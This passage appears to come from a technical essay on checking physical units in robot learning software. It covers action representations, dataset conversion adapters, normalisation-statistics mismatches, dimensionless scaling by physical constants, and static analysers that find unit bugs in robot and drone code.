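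The file also gives the physics time step in seconds, whereas Isaac Sim's physics scene takes the number of steps per second. If the receiving program declares both units, a dimension-only check rejects 0.005 s in a field that should hold 200 Hz. NVIDIA gives an example of a different mistake, in which a Spot robot is simulated at 60 Hz with a controller designed for 500 Hz. Both kinds of check accept the 60 Hz value because it has the correct unit.

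Isaac Lab's *IO Descriptors 101* describes a more informative export file, which labels observations with units such as "rad/s". A receiving program could compare these with its own units at run time. For joint actions, the file lists the joint names, scale, offset and clip limits but no unit, so the program could not check the units of the numbers that move the motors. Adding a unit to the action entries would be a small change. The exporter should take it from the type of the scale, because a fixed text label could be wrong in the same way as a fixed "N-s" in the AMD file.

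Isaac Lab has another export path, described in *Exporting Policies with LEAPP*, that packages the scaling and offset with the network, so nobody has to rebuild them by hand. It then replays recorded data and checks that the exported version gives the same outputs as the original. This check would catch a scale lost during export, but not an action specification that was wrong in training, because both versions would contain the same error.

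### Positions, displacements and velocities

An action can be a target position, a displacement, a velocity or a torque, and all four look the same in a configuration file. In Isaac Lab, all four kinds of joint action have the same two settings, a scale and an offset, both plain numbers. An mjlab example sets the scale to 0.5 for the arm joints' position and 10.0 for the wheels' speed, meaning 0.5 rad and 10 rad/s. If a programmer switches the arm to speed control and leaves its scale at 0.5, the program still runs. If the scale were declared in radians, a dimension-only check would reject the change.

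If a controller makes 50 decisions a second and commands a robot's hand to move at 0.5 m/s, the hand should move 0.5 m/s × 0.02 s = 0.01 m per step. A program that reads the number as a displacement in metres will command a move of 0.5 m per step, 50 times too far. The table compares this with three other misreadings.

| Meaning of the number | How the program reads it | Result | Dimension-only or unit-level check |
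|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m per step at 50 Hz | 50 times too fast | both reject |
| 1 cm per step at 10 Hz | 1 cm per step at 30 Hz | 3 times too fast | both accept |
| 0.1 rad from the default angle | 0.1 rad from the current angle | joint keeps turning | both accept |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 cm from the starting point | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 cm from the previous position | 15 cm travelled instead of 5 cm | both accept |

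The second misreading matters when a team combines recordings made at different rates. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) aligns displacement actions from several datasets because a lower frame rate makes each step longer, even though the robots move at similar speeds. A programmer could declare "step" as a unit and store displacements in metres per step. Dividing by Δt in seconds per step then gives m/s. A dimension-only check detects a missing division, but not a Δt from the wrong dataset. Storing the velocity avoids the problem, since each robot can multiply it by its own control period.

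The last misreading comes from action chunks, which are sequences of future actions that a policy predicts at once. A displacement in a chunk may be measured from the previous predicted position ("step-wise") or from the robot's position at the start of the chunk ("chunk-wise"). *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a real arm, and the chunk-wise version scored about 10% higher on average. In the step-wise version, the robot adds up the displacements and their errors, so the worst-case error grows with the length of the chunk.

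Feng and colleagues ran more than 13,000 trials on real robots and found that displacements consistently worked better than absolute targets. They also complain that published results often depend on undocumented control choices. Their classification could mislead a programmer who is adding units, because it labels displacements "1st-order", as if they were time derivatives. Displacements are still in metres or radians, and a low-level position controller carries them out.

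Separate types for readings and differences don't catch the last two misreadings, because adding a difference to any reading is legal. To catch them, the programmer would have to give each kind of displacement its own named type and let only the matching function convert it into a target.

Those types do help with a mistake that a user of GR00T, NVIDIA's robot model, could have made. In *How should 10 Hz GR00T relative actions be aligned*, chenjason7026 had a policy running at 10 Hz and a controller running at 30 Hz, and asked whether to split each action into three. The reply explained that GR00T's standard interface has normally already converted displacements into targets, so the controller should hold each target for three ticks or interpolate between targets. Dividing a target of 0.6 rad by three gives 0.2 rad, which is a valid angle but the wrong target. Both kinds of unit check accept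 the division, but a checker that separates readings from differences rejects it, because only a difference can be divided.

Programs can also confuse joint angles with hand positions. Raysolo, in *my current issues with setting up groot*, trained a policy on 31 joint angles and then found that the simulated environment expected 28 numbers that included target wrist poses. A simple length check could have caught that mismatch. But mjlab describes an absolute hand pose with seven numbers, three for position and four for orientation, and many robot arms have seven joints. A length check would miss an error there, while a dimension-only check would still reject the three position numbers, because they are in metres and joint angles are not.

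### Conversions between robot datasets

Policies that learn from demonstrations often train on recordings from many robots, each with its own conventions. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), from the car maker Li Auto, describes a model trained on about 4,200 hours of robot and human demonstrations. The robot data came from four datasets and covered six kinds of robot. The team wrote an adapter for each dataset to convert its numbers to a shared format: joint angles in radians, hand positions in metres, base velocities in m/s and rad/s, and gripper positions from 0 (open) to 1 (closed).

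Grippers needed the most varied conversions. The Galaxea dataset stores gripper commands from 0 to 100, in the opposite direction to the shared scale, so a command of 30 becomes 1 − 30/100 = 0.7. The AgiBot dataset's gripper commands already fit the shared scale, but it records the gripper's measured state in millimetres. For a gripper that opens to at most 100 mm, a measured opening of 30 mm also becomes 0.7.

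The recordings from Galaxea's mobile base contain steering angles and wheel speeds, while the commands are velocities of the whole base. Converting between them required geometry as well as a change of unit. For example, a wheel with a radius of 0.1 m that turns at 5 rad/s rolls at 0.5 m/s. If it points 30 degrees to the left, that is 0.43 m/s forwards and 0.25 m/s sideways.

Unit types could enforce a good part of this, provided that the adapter declares the unit of every column it reads and every value it returns:

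| Mistake in the adapter | Dimension-only check | Unit-level check |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper opening in mm used without dividing by the full opening | rejects | rejects |
| Opening in mm divided by a full opening in m | accepts | rejects |
| Galaxea command not divided by 100 | accepts | rejects if percent is a declared unit |
| Galaxea command not reversed | accepts | accepts |
| Wheel speed in rad/s not multiplied by the radius | rejects | rejects |
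| Steering angle in degrees passed to the cosine | accepts | rejects if degrees are labelled |
| Torso position used as torso velocity | rejects | rejects |
| Millimetre column declared in metres | accepts | accepts |

The torso row reflects a real difference between the robots. AgiBot's torso actions are positions and Galaxea's are velocities, and the team kept them in separate slots.

Other teams reverse the direction of Li Auto's gripper scale. In both *PDRVLA* (2026) and *TAPESTRY* (2026), 0 is closed and 1 is open. A value of 0.9 copied from either into Li Auto's format would turn a nearly open gripper into a nearly closed one, and a unit checker wouldn't catch the error because both values are pure numbers. A programmer could declare "opening" and "closing" as separate units, which would force every program to call a conversion function, but the checker still couldn't verify that the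 function reverses the scale correctly.

Li Auto's model also receives its action conventions as text in the prompt, for example that joint actions are displacements from the start of the chunk and that 0 means an open gripper. A named type would hold the same information. But the text only conditions the network's output, so a wrong description would not produce an error message.

The error in the last row of the table is the hardest to prevent, because the recordings contain plain numbers and the checker cannot verify the unit the adapter declares. With the full opening set to 0.1 m, a 30 mm reading declared as 30 m gives a gripper value of −299, which any range test would catch. If the adapter takes the full opening from the same mislabelled column, the wrong unit cancels and the result is correct, but this cannot happen with a hand position, which has no second value to cancel the error.

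*MachEmbodied-U0* uses a separate reader for each source to establish what each column means and which unit it uses. Establishing this is the same work as finding the units of a thruster equation. *PDRVLA* rejects an entire episode if the units of any value in it can't be recovered.

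## What happens to units at the neural network

Unit types can track a joint speed into the reward and a target angle out to the motors, but they can't track units through the policy from observation to action. A neural network computes with plain numbers, so values lose their units at its input and regain them at its output. The conversion constants at those two points determine what the network's numbers mean, and a program can use the wrong constants without causing a unit error.

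### Units inside a layer

A typical neural-network layer computes

h = tanh(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is a matrix of learned coefficients, and b is a list of learned constants known as biases. (Engineers usually call the entries of W weights, but they are unrelated to the weights in a reward.)

Suppose a layer computes tanh(Wx + b), where x holds joint speeds in rad/s and W and b hold plain numbers. Then Wx is in rad/s, so even a dimension-only check rejects adding b. Without b, the check would still reject the tanh, which takes only plain numbers.

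The layer passes the unit check if its coefficients have units. By the rule for matrices with mixed units, a coefficient that multiplies a joint speed is in s/rad, and one that multiplies a height is in m⁻¹. But if the checker infers these units, the check is as empty as it was for inferred reward weights, and it accepts joint angles in place of joint speeds. Declaring the units would catch this swap, but all the coefficients for one input have the same unit, so this amounts to declaring a unit for each of the Lite3's 117 inputs. That is easier to do in the code that assembles the observation.

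Training adds another obstacle. The basic training step changes each coefficient w by −η · ∂E/∂w, where E is the error to reduce and η is the learning rate. If E is a pure number and w is in s/rad, the derivative is in rad/s, so η must be in s²/rad². For a coefficient in m⁻¹, η must be in m⁻². Training programs normally use one plain number for both, so a unit checker would reject the step.

The rejection reflects a real problem. Programs usually start with random coefficients of similar size, whatever the inputs measure. With a coefficient of 0.5, a speed of 0.6 m/s gives tanh(0.3) = 0.29 and a speed of 0.06 m/s gives tanh(0.03) = 0.03. In millimetres per second, the same speeds give tanh(300) and tanh(30), which both round to 1, so the difference between the speeds is lost.

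Some networks do respect units. Many use the function ReLU in place of tanh, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive k,

ReLU(k·x) = k·ReLU(x)

A network made only of ReLU layers without biases therefore satisfies f(k·x) = k·f(x). A unit-polymorphic function that takes numbers in any unit u and returns numbers in u scales the same way, so the network could have that type in F#. A bias breaks this property. ReLU(2x + 1) turns 3 m into 7, but it turns 300 cm into 601 instead of 700. If the programmer declared the bias in metres, the function would work only for metres.

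Leaving out the biases is rarely practical for a robot, because all the inputs would need the same unit and doubling them would have to double the outputs. If such a policy leaned in response to a gentle push, it would have to lean twice as far, rather than take a step, when a harder push doubled every input.

### The constants on either side

In practice, programmers convert physical values to unitless numbers before passing them to the network, then convert its outputs back. When a policy learns from demonstrations, the constants used in these conversions are usually normalisation statistics, which are offsets and scales computed from a dataset. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the normalisation methods in several models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

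| Method | Normalised value | Models that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile | position within a range between two percentiles | OpenVLA, CogACT, HybridVLA |
| Z-score | distance from the mean, in standard deviations | π0, DiVLA |
| Min-max | position between the smallest and largest values | GR00T N1 |

Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, give the percentile version as a formula. If q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of an action a in the dataset, the normalised value is

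z = 2(a − q₀₁)/(q₉₉ − q₀₁) − 1

and the conversion back is

a = q₀₁ + (z + 1)/2 · (q₉₉ − q₀₁)

Most actions in the dataset thus fall between −1 and 1. Hong and colleagues add a tiny constant to the width q₉₉ − q₀₁ to avoid dividing by zero. The constant needs the same unit as the action, so F# would reject 1e-8 written without a unit.

Unit types catch some mistakes with these formulas. If a is in millimetres and the percentiles are in centimetres, a unit-level check rejects the subtraction, but a dimension-only check accepts it. If the program sends z to a field in centimetres without converting it back, both checks reject it.

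### A correctly typed move in the wrong direction

Suppose forward movement ranges from −1 to 3 cm per step in one dataset and from −2 to 2 cm in another. A program encodes a move with the first dataset's statistics and decodes it with the second's.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original move | | +0.5 cm |
| Encode with the source range | 2 × (0.5 cm + 1 cm)/4 cm − 1 | −0.25 |
| Decode with the target range | −2 cm + 0.375 × 4 cm | −0.5 cm |

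The robot moves backwards instead of forwards, and both kinds of check accept every step. The encoded value is a pure number and does not include the range it came from.

In general, decoding with the wrong range turns a move a into

a′ = m_target + (w_target/w_source)(a − m_source)

where m is the midpoint of a range and w is its width. In the example, the widths are equal and the midpoints differ by 1 cm, so every move comes out 1 cm too far back. A command to stay still becomes a 1 cm step backwards. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings have the same difficulty.

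Unequal widths can change the direction too. If the midpoints match but the target range is half as wide for sideways movement, a move of 1 cm forward and 1 cm left becomes 1 cm forward and 0.5 cm left. The robot heads 27 degrees to the left instead of 45.

This mix-up is easy to make with published models. According to its model card, users of OpenVLA should convert the model's outputs, which represent small movements of the robot's hand, with statistics for the particular robot and dataset. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, tested what happens when a user picks the statistics of a related dataset. He took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, encoded their actions with the correct statistics, decoded them with the wrong ones and replayed them from the same starting positions.

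| Task suite | Successes with correct statistics | Successes with each wrong set |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | 8, 5 and 2 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 4, 3 and 0 |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0 for all four sets |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 1, 0 and 0 |

The scores in the second column are perfect because Tai kept only demonstrations that succeeded when decoded correctly. For the most damaging set on the Goal suite, moving the statistics only a quarter of the way towards the wrong values cut successes from 28 to 17. A replayed arm can't detect that it has missed an object, but a live policy might do so and correct some of these errors.

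The decoding formula also has to match the encoding formula. Tai decodes with q₀₁ + z(q₉₉ − q₀₁), which suits values between 0 and 1. Even with the correct source range, this formula turns the example's −0.25 into −2 cm instead of +0.5 cm. Tai's replays shouldn't be affected, because his encoding and decoding evidently match, but someone who combined his decoder with the encoder of Hong and colleagues would get wrong moves that pass every unit check.

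### A type for each set of statistics

The remedy is to label normalised values with the statistics that produced them. F#'s unit system can do this, even though the label isn't a physical unit. The programmer declares a label for each set of statistics, such as `bridge` and `ur5`, and attaches it both to the statistics and to the values encoded with them:

`type Stats<[<Measure>] 'd, [<Measure>] 'u> = { low: float<'u>; high: float<'u> }`

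`let restore (s: Stats<'d,'u>) (z: float<'d>) : float<'u> = s.low + (float z + 1.0) / 2.0 * (s.high - s.low)`

Here `'u` is the physical unit and `'d` is the label. The function `restore` works for any statistics, but both inputs must have the same label, so passing it a `float<bridge>` and the statistics for `ur5` is a type error. F# would still let a program add two normalised values, which is as meaningless as adding two temperatures in Celsius. A wrapper type that allowed no arithmetic would prevent this.

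The network returns plain numbers, so the program has to attach the unit label. The safest place to do this is the function that loads the trained network, provided that it also loads the normalization statistics. According to *Normalization statistics*, a documentation page for the π0 robot model, the developers store these statistics alongside the trained network. A user who trains the model further on new data has to choose between keeping the old statistics and computing new ones. Either can work, but the program that runs the robot has to use the same statistics as the further training.

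If the user selects the statistics by typing a dataset's name when the program starts, a static check can't compare the labels, so the program needs a run-time check, as with a unit stored in a file. Tai recommends storing with each policy a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the statistics. The hash also changes when someone recomputes the statistics under the same name.

Tai proposes another check, which encodes some recorded actions with the intended statistics, decodes them with both those statistics and the set being checked, and measures the average difference. It runs before the robot moves and doesn't need the network. It is less useful for deciding whether a difference is small enough to ignore. On the Object suite, the average difference for the wrong sets ranged from 0.147 to 0.264, and every replay using them failed. Requiring identical statistics is simpler and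 safer.

The label should name the set of statistics, not the dataset. *VLA Foundry* (Mercat, Keh and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework that computes statistics for each dataset and can merge them. The percentiles of a combined dataset can't be calculated from the percentiles of its parts, so the framework estimates them from compact summaries of the data. The merged statistics are a new set and need their own label. The framework can also use separate statistics for each time step in a sequence of actions. If each dataset had only one label, a checker would accept an action for the third step decoded with the statistics for the fifth.

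### Statistics that change as a robot learns

Choosing statistics is harder when a robot learns tasks one after another, because the data for later tasks doesn't exist when training starts. Hong and colleagues compared five ways to handle this on a real two-armed robot. They trained π0.5, a successor to π0, on four sequences of five tasks each, mixing in some data from earlier tasks. They then scored the final policy from 0 to 100 on ten runs of every task.

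| Statistics | Average score | Check with a label for each set |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own, in training and in use | 62.0 | accepts if the output's label can vary by task |
| The first task's throughout | 77.0 | accepts |
| Each task's own in training, the first task's in use | 25.9 | rejects |
| Recomputed at every stage | 59.0 | rejects unless the programmer relabels the network |
| From a separate calibration set, then fixed | 95.3 | accepts |

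The third row shows the mix-up from the example. Its score is worse than it looks because the first task still had the right statistics. A policy that did that task perfectly and failed the other four would average 20.

Recomputing the statistics causes a less obvious mismatch. At each stage, the network has learned to output moves in the old coordinates, and the new statistics change what the same outputs mean. Scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 22.7 points after the robot learned later ones. A checker would flag the mismatch if the network kept the label of the statistics it was trained with, because its old outputs and the new training targets would have different types. The programmer could still override the label, expecting further training to teach the network the new coordinates, but the results suggest that this is a bad idea.

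A label can't show whether the range is suitable. Normalising every task in a single-arm sequence with the first task's statistics gave a score of 97.2 when stacking bowls came first, but only 45.7 when the same tasks began with pressing a button. The button task's range was narrow, so larger movements in later tasks became very large normalised values. A range can also be too wide. An error of 0.05 in the network's output is 1 mm if the range is 4 cm wide, but 2.5 mm if it is 10 cm wide. When Hong and colleagues stretched the calibration ranges by a factor of 2.5, scores fell by about 24 points on both sequences they tested.

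Their own method takes the ranges from eight recordings of an operator reaching, grasping, pushing, picking, placing and rotating, made before the robot starts any of the tasks. It did well in all four sequences, with scores from 92.7 to 98.4. The method depends on anticipating the movements the robot will need, and the experiments used only one robot.

### When the mix-up happens inside the network

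*Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the problem that can occur without a programming error. In its example, a small upward move lies below the midpoint of the range in the robot dataset Bridge, so its normalised value is negative. Decoding that value with Berkeley-UR5's range, whose midpoint is zero, gives a downward move.

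A single network often trains on both the Bridge and UR5 datasets, each encoded with its own statistics. When it controls a UR5 arm, it may reuse a pattern it learned from Bridge. The arm could then move down instead of up, even though the program correctly decodes the output with the UR5 statistics. Labeling each set of statistics can't catch this error, because every label in the program is correct and the pattern carries over through the network's learned weights.

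Duan and colleagues therefore train the network to predict each movement of the robot's hand as a distance and a direction. For a move of 3 cm forward and 4 cm up, the distance is 5 cm and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). They also split each rotation into an angle and an axis. Together, the two changes increase the length of an action from seven numbers to nine.

This makes sense in terms of units, because each component of the direction is a length divided by a length. It is therefore a pure number that means the same thing in every dataset, and only the distance and the angle need statistics. If the program decodes the distance as 2.5 cm instead of 5 cm, the hand moves half as far but still in the right direction. The direction of a tiny move is mostly noise, so the training gives it less weight.

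The table gives success rates for policies that represent each number in an action by one of 256 evenly spaced values.

| Test | Ordinary actions | Distance and direction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, simulated | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| Simulated Bridge tasks, trained on Bridge only | 40.0% | 40.7% |
| Simulated Bridge tasks, trained on five datasets | 33.0% | 43.3% |
| Four tasks on a real arm, no earlier robot training | 60.0% | 73.3% |

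The two Bridge rows come closest to testing the carry-over problem. Adding four more datasets hurt the ordinary policy and slightly helped the new one, which widened the gap from 0.7 to 10.3 percentage points over 300 trials. The ordinary policy still did better on two of the four tasks.

It isn't clear how much of that gap comes from preventing reversed moves. In the mixed training, the new method also used one shared set of statistics for distances, while the ordinary policy used separate statistics for each dataset. Duan and colleagues didn't test ordinary actions with shared statistics, but they argue that a range wide enough for every dataset would leave too few of the 256 values for datasets with small movements. The improvement on LIBERO must have another cause, because that training used a single dataset. Duan and colleagues suggest that separating distance from direction helps the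 network recognise the same path at different speeds. In a test with demonstrations recorded at five speeds, the new method reduced the average path error by 20.5%.

### Scaling by physical constants

A program can also make its numbers dimensionless by dividing them by properties of the robot, such as its mass and leg length, instead of by statistics from a dataset. This method is based on a theorem that the physicist Edgar Buckingham published in 1914. If a relation between n physical quantities holds in any system of units, and the quantities involve d independent dimensions, the relation can usually be rewritten in terms of n − d dimensionless numbers.

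For example, the formula for kinetic energy relates three quantities (energy, mass and speed) with two independent dimensions, which leaves one pure number, E/(mv²). That number must be constant, which agrees with the scaling result for the energy function.

Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, applies the theorem to controllers. His main example is a motor that swings a pendulum upright. The best torque τ depends on the angle θ, the angular speed θ̇, the mass m, gravity g, the length l, the motor's torque limit τ_max, and a constant q that sets the cost of position errors and has the unit of torque. These eight quantities involve mass, length and time, so five pure numbers are enough:

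τ/(mgl), θ, θ̇√(l/g), τ_max/(mgl), q/(mgl)

If the last two are equal for two pendulums, the pendulums have the same best policy when it is written in pure numbers, so a controller for one works for the other once its inputs and output are scaled. Suppose the first pendulum has a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, and the second has the same mass but is 2 m long, with twice the torque limit and twice the q. When the second swings at 2 rad/s, the program looks up the first controller's torque for 2 × √2 = 2.83 rad/s and doubles it.

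Girard computed the best controllers for nine pendulum problems, divided into three groups. Problems in the same group had the same values for the last two numbers. After scaling, the controllers within each group matched, apart from small errors caused by his grid. The method does not guarantee that controllers from different groups will match.

Charvet and colleagues apply this idea during training, using policies with dimensionless states and actions. They trained on one pendulum and one cartpole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), then changed the masses and lengths. The dimensionless policies succeeded over a wider range of masses and lengths than ordinary policies did. The success rate is an imperfect measure because it counts any episode that ends with the system nearly motionless, so a pendulum hanging straight down could count as a success. A second measure, based on reward, also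 favoured the dimensionless policies.

Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, instead scale the inputs and outputs of a policy already trained in ordinary units. "Zero-shot" means the policy gets no further training on the new system. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum, a real pendulum and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. On the real pendulum, they varied the mass from 0.74 to 1.73 kg, the length from 0.31 to 0.44 m and the torque limit from 0.93 to 3.1 N·m. In the three setups they treated as equivalent, τ_max/(mgl) is about 0.41.

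The scaled policies performed as well as the original on equivalent systems and generally better than unscaled policies on others. But equivalence is hard to achieve for a complex robot. For HalfCheetah, it depends on joint stiffness, damping, motor inertia, the length of every body part and, according to Pascoa and colleagues, the simulator's time step. By their rule, a robot with legs four times as long would need a control period twice as long.

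Unlike scaling with percentile statistics, scaling with physical constants can't turn a forward move into a backward one, because it only multiplies by positive numbers and so keeps zero at zero. However, it doesn't ensure that the values fill a convenient range for the network, and someone has to measure the constants.

### Testing published formulas

A unit check can also catch more errors when actions are normalized by physical scales than by percentiles. Percentiles have the same unit as the action, so normalizing by them always gives a pure number. Dividing by a scale built from mass, length and gravity gives a pure number only if the exponents are right, so the check can catch a wrong exponent.

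The paper by Charvet and colleagues is a real test case. Its main table contains an incorrect angular speed, which the appendix repeats in squared form, and several other formulas are worth checking. The table also includes a formula from Pascoa and colleagues, whose pendulum and HalfCheetah speeds are correctly scaled.

| Formula intended to be a pure number | What remains | Dimension-only check |
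|---|---|---|
| Cart speed, main table: ẋ/L | s⁻¹ | rejects |
| Cart speed, appendix: ẋ²/(Lg) | nothing | accepts |
| Angular acceleration, appendix: θ̈g/L | s⁻⁴ | rejects |
| Pendulum torque, appendix: u/(Mg) | m | rejects if u is declared as a torque |
| HalfCheetah's forward-reward weight: w_f√(g/l₀³) | m⁻² | rejects |

The main table gives the cart's speed as ẋ/L, which isn't a pure number, and this error would affect how a policy transfers. If the pole becomes four times longer, the correct value, ẋ/√(Lg), halves, but ẋ/L falls to a quarter. The appendix uses ẋ²/(Lg), which is dimensionless, but squaring removes the sign. This formula would pass a unit check even though a policy that received it could not distinguish leftward from rightward motion.

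A wrong declaration can let a wrong formula pass the checker, as the pendulum's torque shows. The appendix calls u a torque but lists it with the dimension of a force, M·L·T⁻², so u/(Mg) passes as dimensionless. If u is declared correctly, the checker finds a leftover length, and the formula has to be u/(MgL).

The link to the paper's code is hidden, so a reader can't tell whether the experiments used these formulas. A checker would have caught the dimensional errors only if the program required dimensionless values at the network's input. Even then, a programmer who got an error there could strip the unit from ẋ/L, and the wrong value would reach the network. The code that feeds the network should therefore not strip units and should accept only values that are already dimensionless.

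A correct formula still gives the wrong torque if it uses another robot's constants. The torque scale is about 35 N·m for a 12 kg robot with 0.3 m legs and about 141 N·m for a 24 kg robot with 0.6 m legs, so an output of 0.2 means 7 N·m on the first and 28 N·m on the second. If a program uses the larger robot's constants on the smaller one, the torque has the right sign but is four times too large. Both kinds of unit check accept this error, but a label for each robot, attached in the same way as the labels for statistics, would catch it.

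## Choosing a checker: what the tools have found and what they cost

Few teams would rewrite a Python training framework, or the C++ code on the robot, in F# to get a unit check. Only two of 3,484 robotics repositories on GitHub contained any F#. In practice, a programmer has to add the check to existing code, using a unit library, an analyser that infers the units, units written in comments, or a test that rescales the inputs.

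### Unit libraries

A unit library adds number types that carry a unit. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) lists about ten such packages for Python, C++ and Julia. The C++ package, Boost.Units, makes the unit part of a variable's type, so the compiler rejects code with inconsistent units before the program runs.

Programmers have to write a unit type for every variable they want checked. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this a major drawback and reports that popular open-source drone software uses no unit libraries. Unit libraries are also rare in other robot software. Only 18 of the 3,484 repositories (0.5%) used Boost.Units.

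McKeever cites a survey in which scientific programmers said unit libraries were inconvenient because they worked poorly with other tools, cluttered the code and slowed it down by checking units at run time. The programmers also objected to having to learn a library and rewrite existing programs to use it.

Python libraries generally check at run time. saiunit's *Unit-Aware Type Annotations* documents one for JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code to make it faster. With it, a velocity-tracking term could begin like this:

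`@validate_units(strict=True)`

`def track(error: u.Quantity[u.meter / u.second], std: u.Quantity[u.meter / u.second]):`

Without `strict=True`, the decorator checks only dimensions, so the function accepts a tolerance in centimetres per second. This is harmless as long as the library keeps track of the unit, but if the function strips the unit and uses the bare number, the result is wrong. The 4 in the Lite3's tracking term is tied to a particular unit, and the documentation recommends strict checking for functions that contain such constants.

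`validate_units` checks only a function's inputs. For a weighted reward term, the result matters more, because it has to be a pure number. Another saiunit decorator, `check_units`, also checks the result. Pyright can't check units with either decorator, because the type it reads for each input is just `Quantity`.

A unit library may also be incompatible with compilation. JAX traces a function before compiling it, which means running it on placeholder values to record the operations. *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends* (2026), which describes a program for modelling the motion of stars in galaxies, notes that JAX cannot trace quantities from astropy, an established Python unit library. *unxt* (Starkman, 2026) presents a package that brings astropy's units into JAX.

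galpy takes a simpler route. It converts every input to its internal units before the numerical code starts, and attaches units to the results afterwards. This works with PyTorch too, which matters here because Isaac Lab and mjlab compute their rewards in PyTorch. The weak point is that galpy assumes a parameter supplied as a plain JAX or PyTorch array is already in internal units, so an unlabelled number in the wrong unit gets through.

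### What analysers have found in robot code

An analyser infers units from existing code. Phriky-Units does this for C++ programs built on ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used set of libraries that lets the parts of a robot's software exchange messages. It looks up the documented unit of each standard message field in a table, follows that unit through assignments and arithmetic, and reports any inconsistency. The programmer doesn't have to add anything to the code.

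In the late 2010s, its developers ran it on the 3,484 repositories, which contained 5.95 million lines of relevant code. It reported 357 inconsistencies in 211 (6%) of the repositories.

| Type of inconsistency | Reports |
|---|---|
| The same variable receives values in different units | 267 |
| Addition or subtraction of different units | 61 |
| Comparison of different units | 29 |

In one program, a distance calculation squared the error in x but not the error in y, and so added square metres to metres.

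One message type, Twist, accounted for 148 of the reports, or 41%. A Twist holds three linear and three angular velocities, and many robots receive movement commands as Twists. Some programmers stored the robot's heading, an angle, in a field meant for its turning rate. Others added the velocities to a position without multiplying by time. A learned controller has the same problem when a program treats a velocity action as a displacement, and a dimension-only check catches the error in both cases.

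The 6% is a rough figure. Phriky-Units can't determine the units of variables not connected to a ROS message, so it misses some errors. But only 87% of its reports were correct in an earlier evaluation, and about 30% of the code was duplicated. Some of the correct reports also concern programs that work. For example, if every part of a program treats the turning-rate field as a heading, the robot behaves properly until someone connects it to other software.

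*Phys* (2018), by Kate, Ore and colleagues, covers more variables by adding weaker clues, such as variable names. The tool has a table of 41 common name parts, including "Speed", which probably means the variable is in metres per second. It gives each clue a probability, which is low for names because programmers don't always follow conventions. Appearing inside a sine function, by contrast, is strong evidence that a variable is in radians. Phys combines the clues and picks the most probable unit.

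It found, for example, that a wheeled robot's control code subtracted a speed in m/s from a wheel's measured rotation rate in s⁻¹. A wheel with a radius of 0.1 m has to turn at 10 rad/s to roll at 1 m/s, so a program that commands 1 rad/s drives the robot at a tenth of the intended speed. Kate and colleagues say engineers often blame the motor controller for this kind of fault and adjust its gains.

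On 30 files, Phys assigned units to 783 variables and Phriky-Units to 302. More than 88% of the units Phys assigned were correct. On 90 files, Phys reported about twice as many inconsistencies as Phriky-Units, and 85% of the inconsistencies Phys reported were genuine.

Phys distinguishes degrees from radians, but it treats centimetres and metres as the same unit. Taylor and colleagues describe a bug that such a checker would miss in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones. A function predicts the vertical gap between the drone and an obstacle by subtracting speed × time from the current gap, but the gap is in centimetres and the speed is in metres per second. Suppose the gap is 500 cm and closes at 2 m/s. After 2 seconds, 1 m is left, but the program computes 500 − 4 = 496 and returns 4.96 m. A dimension-only check accepts the subtraction because both values are lengths.

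Their tool, SA4U, is a unit-level check. It takes some units from the definition of MAVLink, the protocol that drones use to communicate with the ground. MAVLink gives distances in metres in more than 450 message fields and in centimetres in 35 others, so mix-ups are easy. SA4U gets further units by running the autopilot in a simulator and comparing its variables with the simulated drone's known state:

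- If a variable always roughly equals the altitude in metres, it is in metres.
- If it is always a fixed multiple of the altitude, the multiple gives the unit. A factor of 100 means centimetres.
- If the altitude always ends up at the variable's value, the variable is a target in the same unit.

SA4U found 14 previously unknown bugs in the autopilots ArduPilot and PX4, and Phys found none of them. SA4U also found five of six known bugs. It checked ArduPilot's 850,000 lines in 37 minutes, less than half the time Phys needed. However, when Taylor and colleagues examined SA4U's reports for five random files, they could confirm only 20 of the 32.

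The 14 bugs are limited evidence for unit checks. Only two were mix-ups between units of the same dimension. In one, a GPS driver did not convert milliseconds to microseconds. According to the paper's table, 12 involved the frame of reference, which is the origin and axes relative to which a value is expressed. SA4U tracks both frames and units, but an ordinary unit check would not track frames.

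*Dimensional Analysis Made Easy* (Taylor, 2024) adds a companion tool, Scalpel, that repairs the errors. In its example, ArduPilot compares a difference in altitude, in centimetres, with a limit in metres. If the limit were 1,000 m, the program would act at 10 m. Scalpel's repair multiplies the limit by 100. But Taylor and colleagues say SA4U can mistake an altitude in metres for one in centimetres, and a repair based on that mistake could put a factor of 100 into correct code.

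### From robot code to training code

These results come from conventional robot and drone software. For rewards and learned policies, they are evidence by analogy.

We can't tell from surveys of bugs in reinforcement learning programs how common unit errors are. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati et al., 2021) examined 761 forum posts and bug reports and sorted the faults into 11 types, such as failing to explore or updating the wrong network. None of the types is a unit error, but the survey excluded ordinary programming mistakes, which probably would have included unit errors.

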